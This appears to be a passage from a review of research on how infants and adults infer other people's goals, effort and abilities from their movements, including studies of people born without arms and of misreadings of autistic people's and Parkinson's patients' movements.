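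Kiraly (2003) found that even young infants attributed a goal to an unfamiliar hand movement when it had an obvious effect. In Woodward's earlier version of the experiment, which lacked this effect, an actor let the back of a hand drop onto a toy, and infants did not treat the toy as the actor's goal. Some researchers concluded from Woodward's result that young infants see goals only in familiar actions such as grasping. Given Kiraly's result, the infants may instead have lacked evidence that the movement achieved anything.

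The two accounts can be partly combined. Robson and Kuhlmeier describe a proposal that infants first identify a goal from cues such as efficiency, and only then use their own motor system to predict how the actor will reach it. The motor system would only need to simulate some way of reaching the goal, not the exact movement. This would explain why infants' motor areas respond even to actions the infants could not perform.

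### Infants who can't reach yet

Infants who have not begun to reach provide the strongest test of the motor-experience account. Liu, Brooks and Spelke tested 152 three-month-olds, none of whom had mitten training. The infants watched videos of a woman reaching over a barrier for a ball. After the barrier disappeared, she reached for the ball either straight across or along the same curved path as before.

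When a woman wore a glove and picked up a ball, infants looked at her curved and straight reaches for about the same time (18.0 and 16.8 seconds). When her hand was bare, they looked slightly longer at the curved reach (9.7 seconds, compared with 8.0 for the straight one). The researchers suspected that picking up is hard for such young infants to understand because they can't see the weight of a ball or the force of a grip. They therefore changed what the reach achieved, so that the ball lit up and made a sound as soon as the woman touched it. Infants then looked at the curved reach for 15.4 seconds and the straight one for 12.4.

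Two controls narrowed down the reason. When the barrier stood behind the ball during habituation, where it blocked nothing, infants looked slightly longer at the straight reach, so they did not simply like curves. When the hand stopped two centimetres short of the ball and the light came on half a second later, the preference for the curved reach disappeared. In a repeat with 52 new infants, those who saw the hand touch the ball looked at the curved reach for 12.2 seconds and the straight one for 7.8. Those who saw the gap and delay again showed no reliable preference.

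Three-month-olds therefore respond to the efficiency of a reach that they can't make, as long as they can see it cause something. Liu, Brooks and Spelke caution that an infant might notice that something has vanished from the hand's familiar path without thinking that the curved reach wastes effort. It is also unclear whether three-month-olds can tell a slightly wasteful reach from a very wasteful one, as six-month-olds can.

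In *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*, Woo, Liu and Spelke (2023) asked why three-month-olds usually fail Woodward's original test. In that test, the hand always goes to the same toy in the same place, so the actor may want the toy or may want to touch that spot. Both goals predict the reaches equally well, so in Bayesian terms the observer's conclusion depends on the prior. Older infants may expect reaches to be for objects, while three-month-olds may have no expectation either way.

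If so, three-month-olds should succeed when the actor's behaviour makes the goal clear. In each of the five experiments, infants watched an actor touch toys and then saw the actor either touch a different toy or go to a different place. The table gives their average looking times in seconds.

| What infants had seen | Different toy | Different place |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches for one toy in one place | 22.0 | 22.0 |
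| Reaches for one toy in two places | 13.2 | 9.5 |
| Reaches for two toys in one place | 7.3 | 13.2 |
| The same, with new arm movements in the test | 9.3 | 15.0 |
| A limp hand falling on one toy in two places | 11.4 | 11.6 |

When the hand had reached for the same toy in different places, infants looked longer if it went to another toy. When it had reached to the same place, whichever toy was there, they looked longer if it went somewhere else. They learned these patterns from at most 14 reaches. In the last experiment, the actor looked away while the back of his hand fell on the toy. The toys still changed colour and a bell still rang, but infants showed no preference, so they had not simply linked a toy with the moment of contact.

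The paper gives a total of 117 infants, but 21 of them took part in two of the experiments. The first experiment took place in a laboratory and the others over video calls with a different actor, which makes it harder to compare the first with the rest. No more than three infants were excluded from any experiment. The last experiment changed the actor's gaze, the motion of his arm and the side of his hand all at once, so it can't show which of these changes made the difference.

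On this evidence, experience with reaching may teach infants which goals are likely, but it may not be how they come to understand that actions have goals. That would fit the inverse planner described in the previous section, which separates the prior over goals from the model of planning.

### Paths or goals?

Some researchers doubt that these experiments show that infants understand goals. Skerry and Spelke (2014) describe the argument that infants could form expectations about the path of an action without thinking the action has a goal. For example, an infant might learn that things curve around obstacles and otherwise go straight.

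Woo and colleagues addressed a version of this objection in the experiment with new arm movements. The actor first sat at one side of the room and reached straight forward. In the test he sat in the middle and had to reach diagonally, so both test events showed an unfamiliar path. Infants still looked longer when he reached for a different place, which a memory of his arm's path can't explain.

Evidence from another measure favours the sceptics. Researchers can track where infants look before an event finishes, rather than how long they look after it. Erin Cannon and Woodward (2012) found that 11-month-olds looked ahead to the toy that a hand had previously chosen, even after the toys had swapped places. Ganglmayer and colleagues (2019) repeated the experiment as part of a multi-laboratory study, *Infants' perception of goal-directed actions*, and did not get the same result. In all of their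 experiments, infants looked ahead along the path that the actor had taken before, whether or not the actor was human.

Both kinds of result could be right. To look ahead, an infant has to work out the goal and look towards it while the action is still going on, whereas looking longer afterwards only requires noticing that something did not fit. But the failed replication makes it risky to assume that infants use goals to predict actions as they happen, which a helper would need to do.

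### How effort reveals value

The efficiency principle lets an observer infer how much an actor wants something, as well as where the actor is going. In *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions* (2017), Liu, Ullman and colleagues tested whether infants can use effort to make this inference. Ten-month-olds watched an animated character that could approach either of two others. It jumped a low barrier to reach one of them but would not jump a medium one. It jumped the medium barrier to reach the other but would not jump a tall one. The character then stood between the two with nothing in its way and approached each in turn.

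The refusals let an observer put both an upper and a lower limit on each reward. Suppose jumping the three barriers takes 1, 2 and 3 units of effort, and the character jumps only when the reward is greater than the effort. The first companion must be worth between 1 and 2, and the second between 2 and 3, so the character should choose the second when both take equal effort to reach. The Bayesian model in the paper makes this inference with probabilities, using the same utility calculus and Bayes' rule that the previous section described for older children. It assumes only that higher jumps take more effort, not exactly how much.

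Infants looked longer when the character chose the companion it had worked less hard to reach (28.4 seconds against 21.8). The number of approaches and refusals was the same for both companions, so infants could not have worked out which one the character preferred by counting choices. Infants showed the same pattern in two further experiments, which replaced the barriers with ramps of different steepness and gaps of different width. No single visible feature, such as the height or length of the path, could explain all three results.

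Across the 80 infants, the average was 27.0 seconds for the less valued companion and 21.6 for the more valued one. Each experiment gave moderate evidence, with p-values between 0.015 and 0.019, but the combined evidence is much stronger. The researchers also compared their model with simpler ones that tracked only costs, only rewards or particular visual cues. Only the full model accounted for both these results and those of earlier infant experiments.

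Liu, Ullman and colleagues don't know where infants get their sense of how hard an action is. Infants may draw on the effort they feel when they lift an arm or hold themselves upright. They may instead use a general idea of how much force it takes to move something, which would need no comparison with their own bodies.

### One agent's easy jump is another's hard one

None of the experiments so far required infants to treat one agent's body differently from another's. A taller wall is harder for almost anyone to jump, so an infant who assumed that a given action takes every agent the same effort would have passed every test. Infants do keep track of individual preferences. Robson and Kuhlmeier report that they don't assume one person wants what another reached for. But infants might still begin with a single model of what bodies can do, and learn only later that people's abilities differ.

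Pomiechowska and Csibra (2022), in *Infants infer motor competence from differences in agent-specific relative action costs*, tested this with ten-month-olds. The infants watched two animated characters, a blue sphere and a yellow cube, travel one at a time towards a target. Walls fell in their path. The weak jumper jumped over a wall 2 units high but walked around a wall 4 units high. The strong jumper jumped over both. The sphere was the weak jumper for some infants and the strong jumper for others, so its shape did not indicate its ability.

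All the walls were the same length, which made the walk around them equally long each time. Write J(h) for the weak jumper's cost of jumping a wall of height h, and W for its cost of walking around. If it always chose the cheaper option, then

J(2) < W < J(4)

In the test, both characters jumped a new wall that was 8 units high. A higher jump takes more effort, so J(8) must be greater than J(4). For the weak jumper, J(4) was already greater than W, so it should have walked. Jumping had always taken the strong jumper less effort than walking, so another jump was consistent with its past behaviour.

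Infants looked at the weak jumper's jump for 27.7 seconds on average and at the strong jumper's for 21.0. Of the 24 infants, 20 looked longer at the weak jumper. The two jumps were the same, and neither character had jumped so high before, so infants must have used what they had learned about each character.

The strength of this evidence depends on the statistic. Pomiechowska and Csibra mainly used a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. It favoured a difference in looking time by about 130 to 1. A conventional t-test on the same data gave much weaker evidence (p = 0.032). The average effect was modest compared with how much infants varied, but the number of infants who showed it is more impressive.

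Another, simpler explanation is that infants noticed the weak jumper jumping more often than before. During familiarization, it had jumped half the time and the strong jumper every time, but in the test both jumped every time. Infants could have noticed this change by counting jumps, without paying any attention to the walls.

The second experiment kept the same sequence of jumps and walks but changed the heights. The familiar walls were now 0.5 and 8 units high, and the test wall was 4.25, exactly halfway between them. The weak jumper's choices now showed only that

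J(0.5) < W < J(8)

This leaves open whether the weak jumper would jump or walk at 4.25. Infants who reasoned about effort would have no firm reason to be surprised when it jumped, but infants who counted jumps would be just as surprised as before, because it again went from jumping half the time to jumping every time.

The 32 infants in this experiment looked at the weak jumper for 25.1 seconds and the strong jumper for 25.2. Seventeen, about half, looked longer at the weak jumper. The Bayes factor favoured no difference by about 5 to 1, short of the 10 to 1 that the researchers had set as strong evidence, but the results of the two experiments differed significantly (p = 0.048). Counting jumps can't explain why infants reacted to the weak jumper in one experiment and not in the other.

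The heights also rule out the possibility that infants remembered only the highest jump each character had made. The weak jumper had never cleared more than 0.5 units before it jumped the 4.25-unit wall, whereas the strong jumper had already cleared 8 units. If infants had relied only on those earlier maximums, they should have looked longer at the weak jumper, but they did not.

Infants could have produced both results without reasoning about effort. They might have learned only that one character walks around tall walls and the other doesn't. A wall of 8 units is clearly tall when the others were 2 and 4, but a wall of 4.25 is neither tall nor short when the others were 0.5 and 8. Making the walls much longer would help to distinguish the two explanations. Infants who reason about effort should then be less surprised when the weak jumper attempts a high jump, because walking around the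 wall has become harder. Pomiechowska and Csibra varied the length of the detour in an earlier experiment with a single character. Ten-month-olds who saw the character walk around short obstacles and jump over long ones inferred that a jump took it more effort than a short walk and less than a long one. The experiments with two characters included no such test.

The equal looking in the second experiment is also slightly surprising if infants judge actions strictly by effort. The strong jumper had cleared 8 units, so it was almost certain to jump 4.25, while the weak jumper might have done either. An inverse-planning model would therefore assign the weak jumper's choice a slightly lower probability. The difference may have been too small to detect with 32 infants, or infants' expectations may be less finely graded than the model's.

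Pomiechowska and Csibra tested 44 and 52 infants in their two experiments and excluded 20 from each, leaving samples of 24 and 32. More than half of those excluded had cried or become too fussy to continue, and many of these had already taken part in another study that day. The researchers preregistered their exclusion rules, and the people who coded the looking times did not know which event an infant was watching. These precautions reduce the risk of bias, but the findings still describe only infants calm enough to finish.

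Even with these reservations, this is the most direct evidence that an observer with little experience of its own can expect the same action to take different agents different amounts of effort. Ten-month-olds can't jump over walls, so they couldn't have judged from their own effort which character would find it easy. They couldn't tell from the characters' appearance either, so they had to learn it from a few examples of what each one did.

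The task was still easier than many that a helper would face. Both characters were clearly heading for the target, and infants saw each of them deal with a low wall and a high one. The only unknown was how much effort each action took for each character. The delivery robot at the library ramp had to infer both where the man was going and whether he could climb stairs, and it had never seen him choose between stairs and a ramp.

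### Costs that may need experience

An actor may want to avoid danger as well as effort. Jumping over a deep trench takes no more effort than jumping over a shallow one of the same width, but a fall would do more harm. *Dangerous Ground* (Liu, Pepe and colleagues, 2022) tested whether infants take this danger into account. In its animations, a character made identical jumps over trenches of different depths and never fell.

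To include danger in the utility calculation, an observer can consider every outcome that an action might have:

utility = Σ P(outcome | action) × R(outcome) − C(action)

A safe landing has a positive reward and an injury has a negative one. To weigh these rewards, infants would have to imagine a fall that never happens. Liu, Pepe and colleagues note that infants might instead treat a jump over a deep trench as unpleasant in itself, without imagining the possible outcomes.

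Thirteen-month-olds inferred that the character preferred the companion for which it had risked the deeper trench. They looked for 24.6 seconds when it later chose the other companion, compared with 21.5 seconds when it chose the preferred one. They also looked longer when it jumped a deep trench even though it could have jumped a shallow one. An online repeat of this second test with 42 infants aged 12 to 15 months found the same result.

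Ten-month-olds were less consistent. They showed no reliable preference in the test of value. In the test of avoiding danger, a group of 30 tested in the laboratory looked longer at the deep jump, but a group of 40 tested online did not. The older and younger infants differed when the researchers pooled the experiments on avoiding danger, but not significantly in the test of value alone.

Most infants begin to stand and walk between these ages. Their own falls, or a parent's alarm when they get too close to an edge, may teach them that heights are dangerous for others too. But memory and planning also improve over the same months, and ten-month-olds might succeed at an easier version of the task. If walking does explain the difference, infants may need some experience of falling to see why an actor would avoid a deep trench, even if they don't need to share the actor's abilities to see that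 a high jump takes effort.

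## Do adults need a matching body to understand an action?

Infants react to wasteful reaches and jumps that they can't make themselves. But adults have spent decades moving their own bodies, and may have come to rely on that experience to make sense of other people's movements. If so, they should understand an action more easily when the person performing it has a body like theirs.

### Running the movement in one's own body

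*Motor simulation theory* holds that observers understand a movement by activating the brain processes that would produce the same movement in their own body, without moving. The theory became popular after neuroscientists discovered mirror neurons in macaque monkeys. These cells respond both when a monkey performs an action and when it sees another individual perform it.

Giacomo Rizzolatti and colleagues proposed the best-known version, called direct matching. Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2023), in *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions*, describe it as having two steps. (An *effector* is the body part that carries out an action.) The observer's brain first translates the movement into the commands that would produce it, then retrieves what those commands achieve when the observer uses them. On this account, an observer who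 sees fingers curl around a mug's handle recognises that the person is picking it up because the observer's own fingers curl that way when picking up mugs.

Unlike inverse planning, direct matching does not require the observer to compare several possible goals. Rizzolatti and colleagues accepted that people can also recognise an action by sight alone, but thought that only matching gives them an immediate understanding of what the action means.

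Some evidence fits the theory. Scientific American's *Basketball players beat sportswriters in this prediction game* describes an experiment in Rome in which professional players, coaches, sports journalists and students watched a man shoot free throws and predicted whether the ball would go in. The players were nearly twice as good as the journalists. Journalists also watch a lot of basketball, so watching alone probably can't explain the gap, though players see many more shots from close by.

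Evidence from brain damage is mixed. Patients whose motor system is damaged often have trouble recognising actions, but the damage usually extends to other areas. Vannuscorps and Caramazza describe a patient, J.R., who found it harder and harder to perform actions over three years as motor areas of the brain wasted away. J.R. still recognised actions as quickly and accurately as healthy people.

People born without arms provide a more direct test, because they can't carry out either step of direct matching for arm movements. They have never performed an arm action, so they have no memory of what one achieves. The brain areas that would normally control the arms control neighbouring body parts instead. If people need motor simulation to understand actions, those born without arms should be slower or less accurate at recognising what others do with their arms.

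### Understanding arm actions without arms

Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2016), in *Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation*, tested this prediction in eight experiments with people born with missing or severely shortened upper limbs. Despite some variability, the participants perceived, anticipated, predicted, comprehended and remembered arm actions as efficiently as people with typical arms. An earlier summary of the experiments, *Motor simulation does not underlie action perception* (Vannuscorps and Caramazza, 2015), reports that the five participants were as accurate and as fast as controls of similar age and education.

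In one task, an actress mimed 20 familiar actions, such as playing a guitar or cutting with scissors, with no objects or background. Participants saw up to 14 clips of each mime, starting with about a third of a second and getting longer, and guessed the action after each one. The score was the number of clips they needed to settle on the right answer.

The 2023 study added three people born without typical arms to the original five and compared all eight with 27 controls. The eight needed a median of 4.3 clips and the controls needed 4.7, so both groups usually recognised a mime from less than a second of movement. A Bayes factor of about 6 favoured the hypothesis that the eight were at least as good as the controls.

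Four of the eight participants had no hands. The others had hands or fingers on short limbs, and one of them had fully working hands just below the shoulders. That participant could presumably simulate some finger movements, if not the movements of a full-length arm. The speed results are also somewhat uncertain. Vannuscorps and Caramazza note that their statistical test for deficits in individuals would detect even a large deficit, of two standard deviations, only about 60% of the time.

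People born without arms might also have developed unusually good visual skills to compensate. Their success would then show that simulation isn't the only way to understand an action, but other people might still rely on it. Patients like J.R. make this explanation less convincing, because they lost the ability to perform actions in adulthood and had not spent a lifetime compensating.

The finding extends beyond naming actions. *Typical predictive eye movements during action observation without effector-specific motor simulation* (Vannuscorps and Caramazza, 2017) found that people born without hands look ahead when they watch hand actions, much as other observers do. Similarly, *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* found that some people born with facial paralysis recognised expressions they could not make.

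### When only moving dots are visible

People born without arms did have trouble with one kind of display, the *point-light animation*, which shows only dots marking an actor's joints. The animations in this task had 12 dots and lasted five seconds. Half showed actions that depend on the arms, such as fishing, and half showed actions that viewers could recognise without seeing the arms, such as walking backward. In a preliminary test, removing the elbow and wrist dots reduced viewers' success at naming the arm actions from 88% to 8%.

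Three of the original five participants recognised significantly fewer arm actions than leg actions, relative to the controls. The other two did slightly better on arm actions. Vannuscorps and Caramazza first concluded from those two that vision alone could be enough to recognise actions even in such sparse displays. They later calculated that about 30% of people with typical arms would show an even larger advantage for arm actions. The two participants might therefore have done even better on arm actions if they could have simulated arm movements.

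The larger group gave a clearer answer:

| Median score out of 20 | Arm actions | Leg actions |
|---|---|---|
| Born without typical arms | 10 | 18 |
| Controls | 14 | 17 |

The gap between arm and leg actions was significantly larger for the seven people in the first row than for the controls (p = 0.008, with a Bayes factor of about 7 in favour of a difference). The eighth participant had no legs either, and she recognised fewer actions of both kinds than the controls. Her result fits the theory, but she took the test by video call and the controls took it in person, which may have contributed to the difference.

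The participants had difficulty with the arm actions only when the dots removed the shape of the body. When they saw an actor mime the same 20 actions in ordinary video, seven of the eight recognised every one, and the eighth missed only the golf swing.

Vannuscorps and Caramazza suggest that people usually recognise an action by matching what they see to a stored description of how that action looks, and that motor simulation helps only when this fails. Covertly imitating a movement may keep it in memory for longer, giving the observer more time to identify it. This fits an earlier finding that people born without arms are worse at remembering hand postures, even for a few seconds. The imitation may also remind observers of an action they perform themselves. Lip-reading plays a similar role, since it helps most people follow a conversation in a noisy room, though they can manage without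 it in a quiet one.

Ostarek and Bottini (2021), in *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*, distinguish three possibilities: simulation could be necessary, useful but not necessary, or of no use. They conclude that the studies of people born without limbs rule out the first possibility for motor simulation but don't show which of the other two is correct. The later result with dots favours the view that simulation is useful but not necessary. That result comes from a small group and an artificial display, although people also have to recognise actions from limited information in daily life, for example in poor light or when furniture hides part of the actor's body.

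### The same goal by hand or by foot

A man whose hands are full may close a drawer with his hip. An observer who matched only movements would have trouble recognizing this as the same action as pushing it shut by hand. Some brain areas respond similarly to an action whichever body part performs it, which is called *effector-independent* coding.

In *Evidence for an effector-independent action system from people born without hands*, Liu, Vannuscorps and colleagues (2020) scanned people as they reached for and grasped objects. Participants born without upper limbs used a foot, and controls used a hand. The primary sensorimotor cortex, which is closely involved in moving and feeling particular body parts, responded selectively to the foot in participants born without upper limbs and to the hand in controls. Parts of the parietal and premotor cortex distinguished reaching from grasping, regardless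 of the limb used. The participants born without upper limbs had never used hands, so they could not have been imagining hand movements.

*Decoding the neural mechanisms of human tool use* reports a similar result for people who planned to reach or grasp with either a hand or a tool. In some parietal and premotor areas, the brain activity that distinguished plans to reach from plans to grasp with the hand also distinguished them with the tool. Other areas distinguished the plans only for the hand or only for the tool. The brain therefore appears to represent both what an action is for and whether a hand or a tool will carry it out. *Are reaching and grasping effector-independent?* found that hand and foot movements are also partly similar when people reach and grasp, although people rarely grasp things with their feet.

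Those experiments concern actions that people perform themselves. In *Decoding tool actions regardless of the observed acting body part*, Moon, Martinez-Addiego and colleagues (2025) scanned seven people born without hands and 18 controls while they watched others use tools with a hand or a foot. In both groups, activity patterns in several parietal and visual areas distinguished simple from complex tool use in the same way for both body parts, so the distinction did not depend on having used hands.

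"Simple" and "complex" are broad categories, and telling them apart is much easier than telling whether someone wants to tighten a screw or remove it. The scans also can't show whether observers use the shared activity to understand the action.

Motor areas can respond to a goal too. In *Action Observation and Effector Independency*, people watched someone grasp an object with a hand, foot, mouth, elbow or knee. The researchers stimulated the observers' motor cortex with magnetic pulses and measured how strongly their hand muscles responded. The response increased even when the actor grasped with a body part other than the hand.

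The researchers suggest that observers use their own hand movements as a template to understand the goal. But the observer's brain would first have to identify the action as a grasp, because a knee moves nothing like a hand. Vannuscorps and Caramazza make this point about people born without hands, whose brains activate areas for the feet and mouth when they watch hand actions. They argue that such motor activity comes after recognition and so can't make recognition possible.

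### Inferring a reach from a model of the body

If adults don't have to imitate a movement to understand it, they may instead work out how a body like the actor's would pursue each possible goal. The efficiency principle affects even what adults think they saw. In *Cues to intention bias action perception toward the most efficient trajectory*, McDonough, Hudson and Bach (2019) showed people a reaching hand that vanished partway and asked them to touch where they had last seen it. When the hand was heading straight for an obstacle, people placed it slightly higher than when the way was clear, as if it had begun to rise. When it arched over empty space, they placed it lower than when there was an obstacle to clear. A ball that moved like a hand produced a similar bias, but one moving in a straight line at constant speed did not.

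Qian, Kryven and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling human intention inference in continuous 3D domains by inverse planning*, built an inverse planner that models the actor's whole body as it reaches. The earlier inverse planners had treated the actor as a dot on a grid. The new model, *Generative Body Kinematics* (*kinematics* is the study of how things move), predicts people's guesses about which object the actor is reaching for.

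The researchers recorded a man and a woman picking up objects from a table and built a simulated skeleton for each, with that person's proportions and joint limits. For every object on the table, a planner then simulated how the skeleton would reach it. The planner looked for movements with a high value of

utility = −p₁d + p₂h − p₃(energy) − p₄(contact)

Here d is the distance from the wrist to the object, and h is the height of the head above the table. The last two terms penalize effort and collisions, and the p values weight each term. The model includes h because diving at the object often takes less energy than reaching for it while staying balanced.

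The model compares these simulated reaches with the real one. It divides the real reach into short stretches, plans ahead from the start of each one, and measures how far the simulated wrist path is from the actual path. It stretches or compresses the timing first, so that the same path at a different speed still counts as a good match. If D is the total mismatch for a goal, then

P(goal | movement) ∝ P(goal) × exp(−βD)

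The researchers gave all the objects the same prior. For example, if β is 1 and the mismatch for the cup is 3 units smaller than for the bowl, the actor is about 20 times as likely to want the cup as the bowl.

This simulation takes a lot of computing, so Qian and colleagues asked whether simpler rules would predict people's guesses equally well. One rule favoured the object closest to the actor's wrist. Another extended the wrist's recent path in a straight line and favoured objects near that line. A third extended the path as a parabola, because limbs attached to joints tend to move in curves. None of these rules involved planning a movement or accounting for obstacles.

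In all three experiments, participants saw part of a reach and clicked on the object they thought the actor wanted. The actor either stood within reach of every object, sat in a chair and had to walk to some of them, or reached around or over a clear plastic barrier. In the first experiment, some participants watched real video with the actor's face blurred, so they could not use gaze to identify the object. Others watched a stick figure made from the recorded movements. The later experiments used only the stick figure.

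| Experiment | Participants | Objects on the table | Where the body model had an advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 18 | Early in standing reaches |
| 2 | 30 | Up to 18, in corrected positions | Early in reaches with the barrier |
| 3 | 30 | 3 to 7 | Early in reaches with the barrier |

In the first experiment, errors in the recorded positions sometimes kept participants from identifying the object even after they had seen the whole reach. To correct this in the second experiment, the researchers moved each object to where the actor's wrist had stopped. The third experiment used fewer objects, so that participants had a better chance of guessing correctly early in the reach, when the models' predictions differed most.

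The researchers fitted each model to guesses about half of the objects and tested it on the rest. The body model's advantage was slight in the first two experiments and clearest in the third, where it predicted most individuals' guesses better than the parabola did when participants had seen 35% or 45% of a reach with the barrier. As the hand neared its target, the simpler rules predicted guesses about as well as the body model, and the parabola did relatively better for standing reaches in the second experiment. People may simulate the body only when they can't easily extend the path by eye.

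One reach over the barrier shows why the body matters. The body model identified an object on the far side as the target as soon as the actor's arm began to rise, because a person reaching for something on the near side would have no reason to lift the arm that high. The parabola could not identify the target until the wrist had passed its highest point. The most-recent-heading rule in the 2009 maze experiments had a similar weakness with obstacles.

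The simulated bodies were simple. They slid on a moving platform because simulating walking took too much computation, and they could not stand on tiptoe to reach further. The researchers also adjusted their strength and stiffness by hand until the movements looked realistic. A better body model might therefore predict people's guesses more accurately. But even a good match would not prove that people run a similar simulation, since they might instead have learned from watching others that a raised arm usually means a distant object.

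The experiments also can't show whether observers had the actor's body or their own in mind, because most of them probably had proportions similar to the actor's. Researchers could test this by showing the same reaches to very tall and very short people and checking whether the actor's measurements or the observers' predict the guesses better.

### A model of a body and the body itself

The computer that ran the Generative Body Kinematics model had no arms, but it had a description of a person's body that included the lengths of the limbs, how far the joints could turn and how much force they could apply. From this description, the planner could work out which movements the person could make, how much effort each would take and how the body would move as a result. Given the measurements of a person with shorter arms, the same program would have predicted how that person would reach.

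An observer who relies on their own body doesn't have to learn this information separately, but has it for only one body. Suppose a tall man watches a short woman lean across a table towards two cups, one 60 centimetres away and the other 80. He can reach 70 centimetres without leaning, so he would lean only for the farther cup. If he interprets her movement as if it were his own, he will conclude that she wants that one. But she can reach only 50 centimetres without leaning, so she would have to lean for either cup, and her lean doesn't show which one she wants. He can avoid this mistake without having arms like hers, as long as he knows how far she can reach.

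A person can know what an arm can do without ever having had one. In *Effect of biomechanical constraints in the hand laterality judgment task*, a man born without arms looked at drawings of hands and said whether each was a left or a right hand. Most people take longer when the hand is in a position that would be awkward to adopt, and researchers had often taken this as evidence that people imagine moving their own hand. The man showed the same pattern and was as fast and accurate as the controls. His response times depended more on how awkward the position was than on how familiar it looked.

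The 2016 experiments found similar knowledge in a task with moving arms. Observers tend to see a moving arm as slightly further along than it is, but only if the arm could comfortably get there. Participants born without typical arms made the same error, with the same exception for awkward positions.

Other studies suggest that this knowledge is less complete without experience of the limb. In *Motor control drives visual bodily judgements*, Maimon-Mor, Schone and colleagues (2020) gave the left-or-right task to 17 people born with one hand, 16 people who had lost a hand and 21 people with two. Those born with one hand were slower when the pictured hand was in a difficult position, and made more errors with pictures of the hand they did have. Those who had lost a hand performed much like the two-handed group. Many of them could still feel a phantom hand, and those who moved it more slowly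 took longer to judge the pictures.

*An Overview of the Body Schema and Body Image* describes a study in which two people born without arms watched pictures that gave the impression of a moving arm. The one who had always felt phantom arms perceived the movement as the controls did, but the other did not. Two people are too few to show that the phantom arms made the difference. Neither this task nor the left-or-right task required anyone to infer a goal, so an observer could do poorly on them and still understand what an actor wants.

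The participants born without arms had all seen other people use their arms every day of their lives. An observer watching an unfamiliar kind of body lacks that experience and would have to learn what the body can do from a few of its actions, as the ten-month-olds did with the strong and weak jumpers.

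## When do people misread someone who moves differently?

Most people have had little practice watching people who move unusually. Edey, Cook and colleagues (2016), in *Interaction takes two*, tested whether differences in movement lead people to misread each other. They asked 16 autistic and 15 non-autistic adults to each act out the words coaxing, mocking, seducing and surprising by sliding two cardboard triangles around a table with magnets held underneath. Viewers later saw only the triangles, so they could not use facial expression, posture or voice as clues.

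The autistic adults' triangles moved with more *jerk*, which is how quickly acceleration changes. A bus that lurches has more jerk than one that pulls away smoothly. Average speed and acceleration did not differ significantly between the groups. Cook, Blakemore and Press (2013), in *Atypical basic movement kinematics in autism spectrum conditions*, had found a larger difference in jerk when people swept one arm from side to side. The arms of 14 autistic adults followed much the same path as those of 15 non-autistic adults, but with about 1.7 times as much jerk.

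Months later, 22 autistic and 24 non-autistic adults watched 48 of the animations. Some had made animations, but nobody saw their own. After each one, they rated from 1 to 50 how well it matched each of the four words. Accuracy was the rating for the intended word minus the average rating for the other three, so a score of zero meant they could not tell the intended word from the rest. The averages below follow from the group means and confidence intervals in the paper.

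| Observers | Autistic people's animations | Non-autistic people's animations |
|---|---|---|
| Autistic | 5.4 | 5.9 |
| Non-autistic | 5.5 | 8.4 |

Non-autistic observers were significantly less accurate with autistic people's animations than with non-autistic people's. Autistic observers did about equally well with both. This difference between the two groups of observers was only just significant (p = 0.048).

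The autistic adults had understood the words. Before moving the triangles, everyone described what they planned to do, and 24 other non-autistic people matched both groups' descriptions to the words equally well.

These results partly support the *double empathy problem*. Davis and Crompton (2021), in *What Do New Findings About Social Interaction in Autistic Adults Mean*, describe it as the view that autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other, and that the difficulty does not lie with autistic people alone. They also cite evidence that autistic people get on more easily with one another. The triangle results did not show this. Both groups of observers scored about the same on autistic people's animations, while non-autistic people read each other notably well.

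Schuster, Okamoto and colleagues (2025), in *A cross-cultural examination of bi-directional mentalising in autistic and non-autistic adults*, repeated the experiment on touchscreens with 49 adults in Britain and 48 in Japan. They used three words for affecting someone's state of mind (arguing, surprising and teasing) and three for actions (following, searching and dancing). Ratings ran from 0 to 100.

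On the state-of-mind words, non-autistic British adults were 7.1 points less accurate with British autistic people's animations than with those of their own group, though there was some doubt that the gap was real. When all six words were included, the gap was 8.6 points and there was much less doubt. The gap was similar for the action words, which matters here because "searching" is much closer to an ordinary goal than "seducing" is. In Japan, non-autistic adults interpreted both groups' animations equally well.

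British autistic observers were again no more accurate with their own group. They were 4.1 points less accurate with autistic people's animations, but this difference could easily be due to chance, and so could the difference between 4.1 and 7.1. The British results support the finding that non-autistic people have trouble reading autistic people's movements, but they don't show that autistic people have any less trouble.

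### What a child does and how

A man can pass a friend a glass gently or rudely. Some psychologists call the manner of an action its *vitality form* and treat it as a clue to the actor's mood. *Differences in Action Style Recognition in Children with Autism Spectrum Disorders* distinguishes how a person acts from what they are doing and why.

Casartelli, Federici and colleagues (2020), in *Neurotypical individuals fail to understand action vitality form in children with autism*, tested whether non-autistic adults could recognise both an action and its manner. Twenty men watched pairs of clips of autistic and non-autistic boys placing a bottle or throwing a ball, either gently or rudely. The clips showed only a few points on the arm, joined by lines. In one task the men judged whether the two actions were the same, and in the other whether the manner was the same.

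The men could nearly always tell placing from throwing. Their average scores correspond to about 94% correct for the autistic boys and 95% for the others, for an observer with no bias towards answering "same" or "different". When they judged manner, the equivalent figures were 73% and 86%, and they took longer to judge the autistic boys' movements.

The recordings suggest why. Non-autistic children usually made rude movements more quickly than gentle ones. Autistic children changed their peak speed and acceleration much as the others did, but they took about as long over both, and in around 30% of cases the rude movement took longer.

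The clips came from only three autistic and three non-autistic boys, so one boy with an unusual style could have changed the result. Distinguishing placing from throwing is also an easy test of whether someone understands an action. Still, the experiment shows that an observer can recognise what someone is doing but misjudge the mood behind it.

### A face that moves less

Parkinson's disease slows the muscles of the face, so many people who have it smile and frown less than they used to. This is called *facial masking*. According to *Social Symptoms of Parkinson's Disease*, masking does not reduce what people feel. In one study the review describes, researchers gave participants a surprise gift. Of those with Parkinson's, 73% smiled, compared with 84% of healthy people, and only 36% gave the kind of smile that wrinkles the corners of the eyes. In another study, described in *Problems with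 Facial Mimicry Might Contribute to Emotion Recognition Impairment*, people with Parkinson's showed less expression during funny videos than healthy people did, but said they were about as amused.

In *Practitioners' impressions of patients with Parkinson's disease*, Tickle-Degnen and Lyons (2004) had novice and expert health practitioners watch videos of patients in a healthcare interview and judge their personalities. Practitioners, especially novices, wrongly saw patients with more facial masking as less extraverted. Novices also wrongly saw them as more neurotic, while experts tended to pick up on better clues. Judgements of conscientiousness were highly accurate and unaffected by masking.

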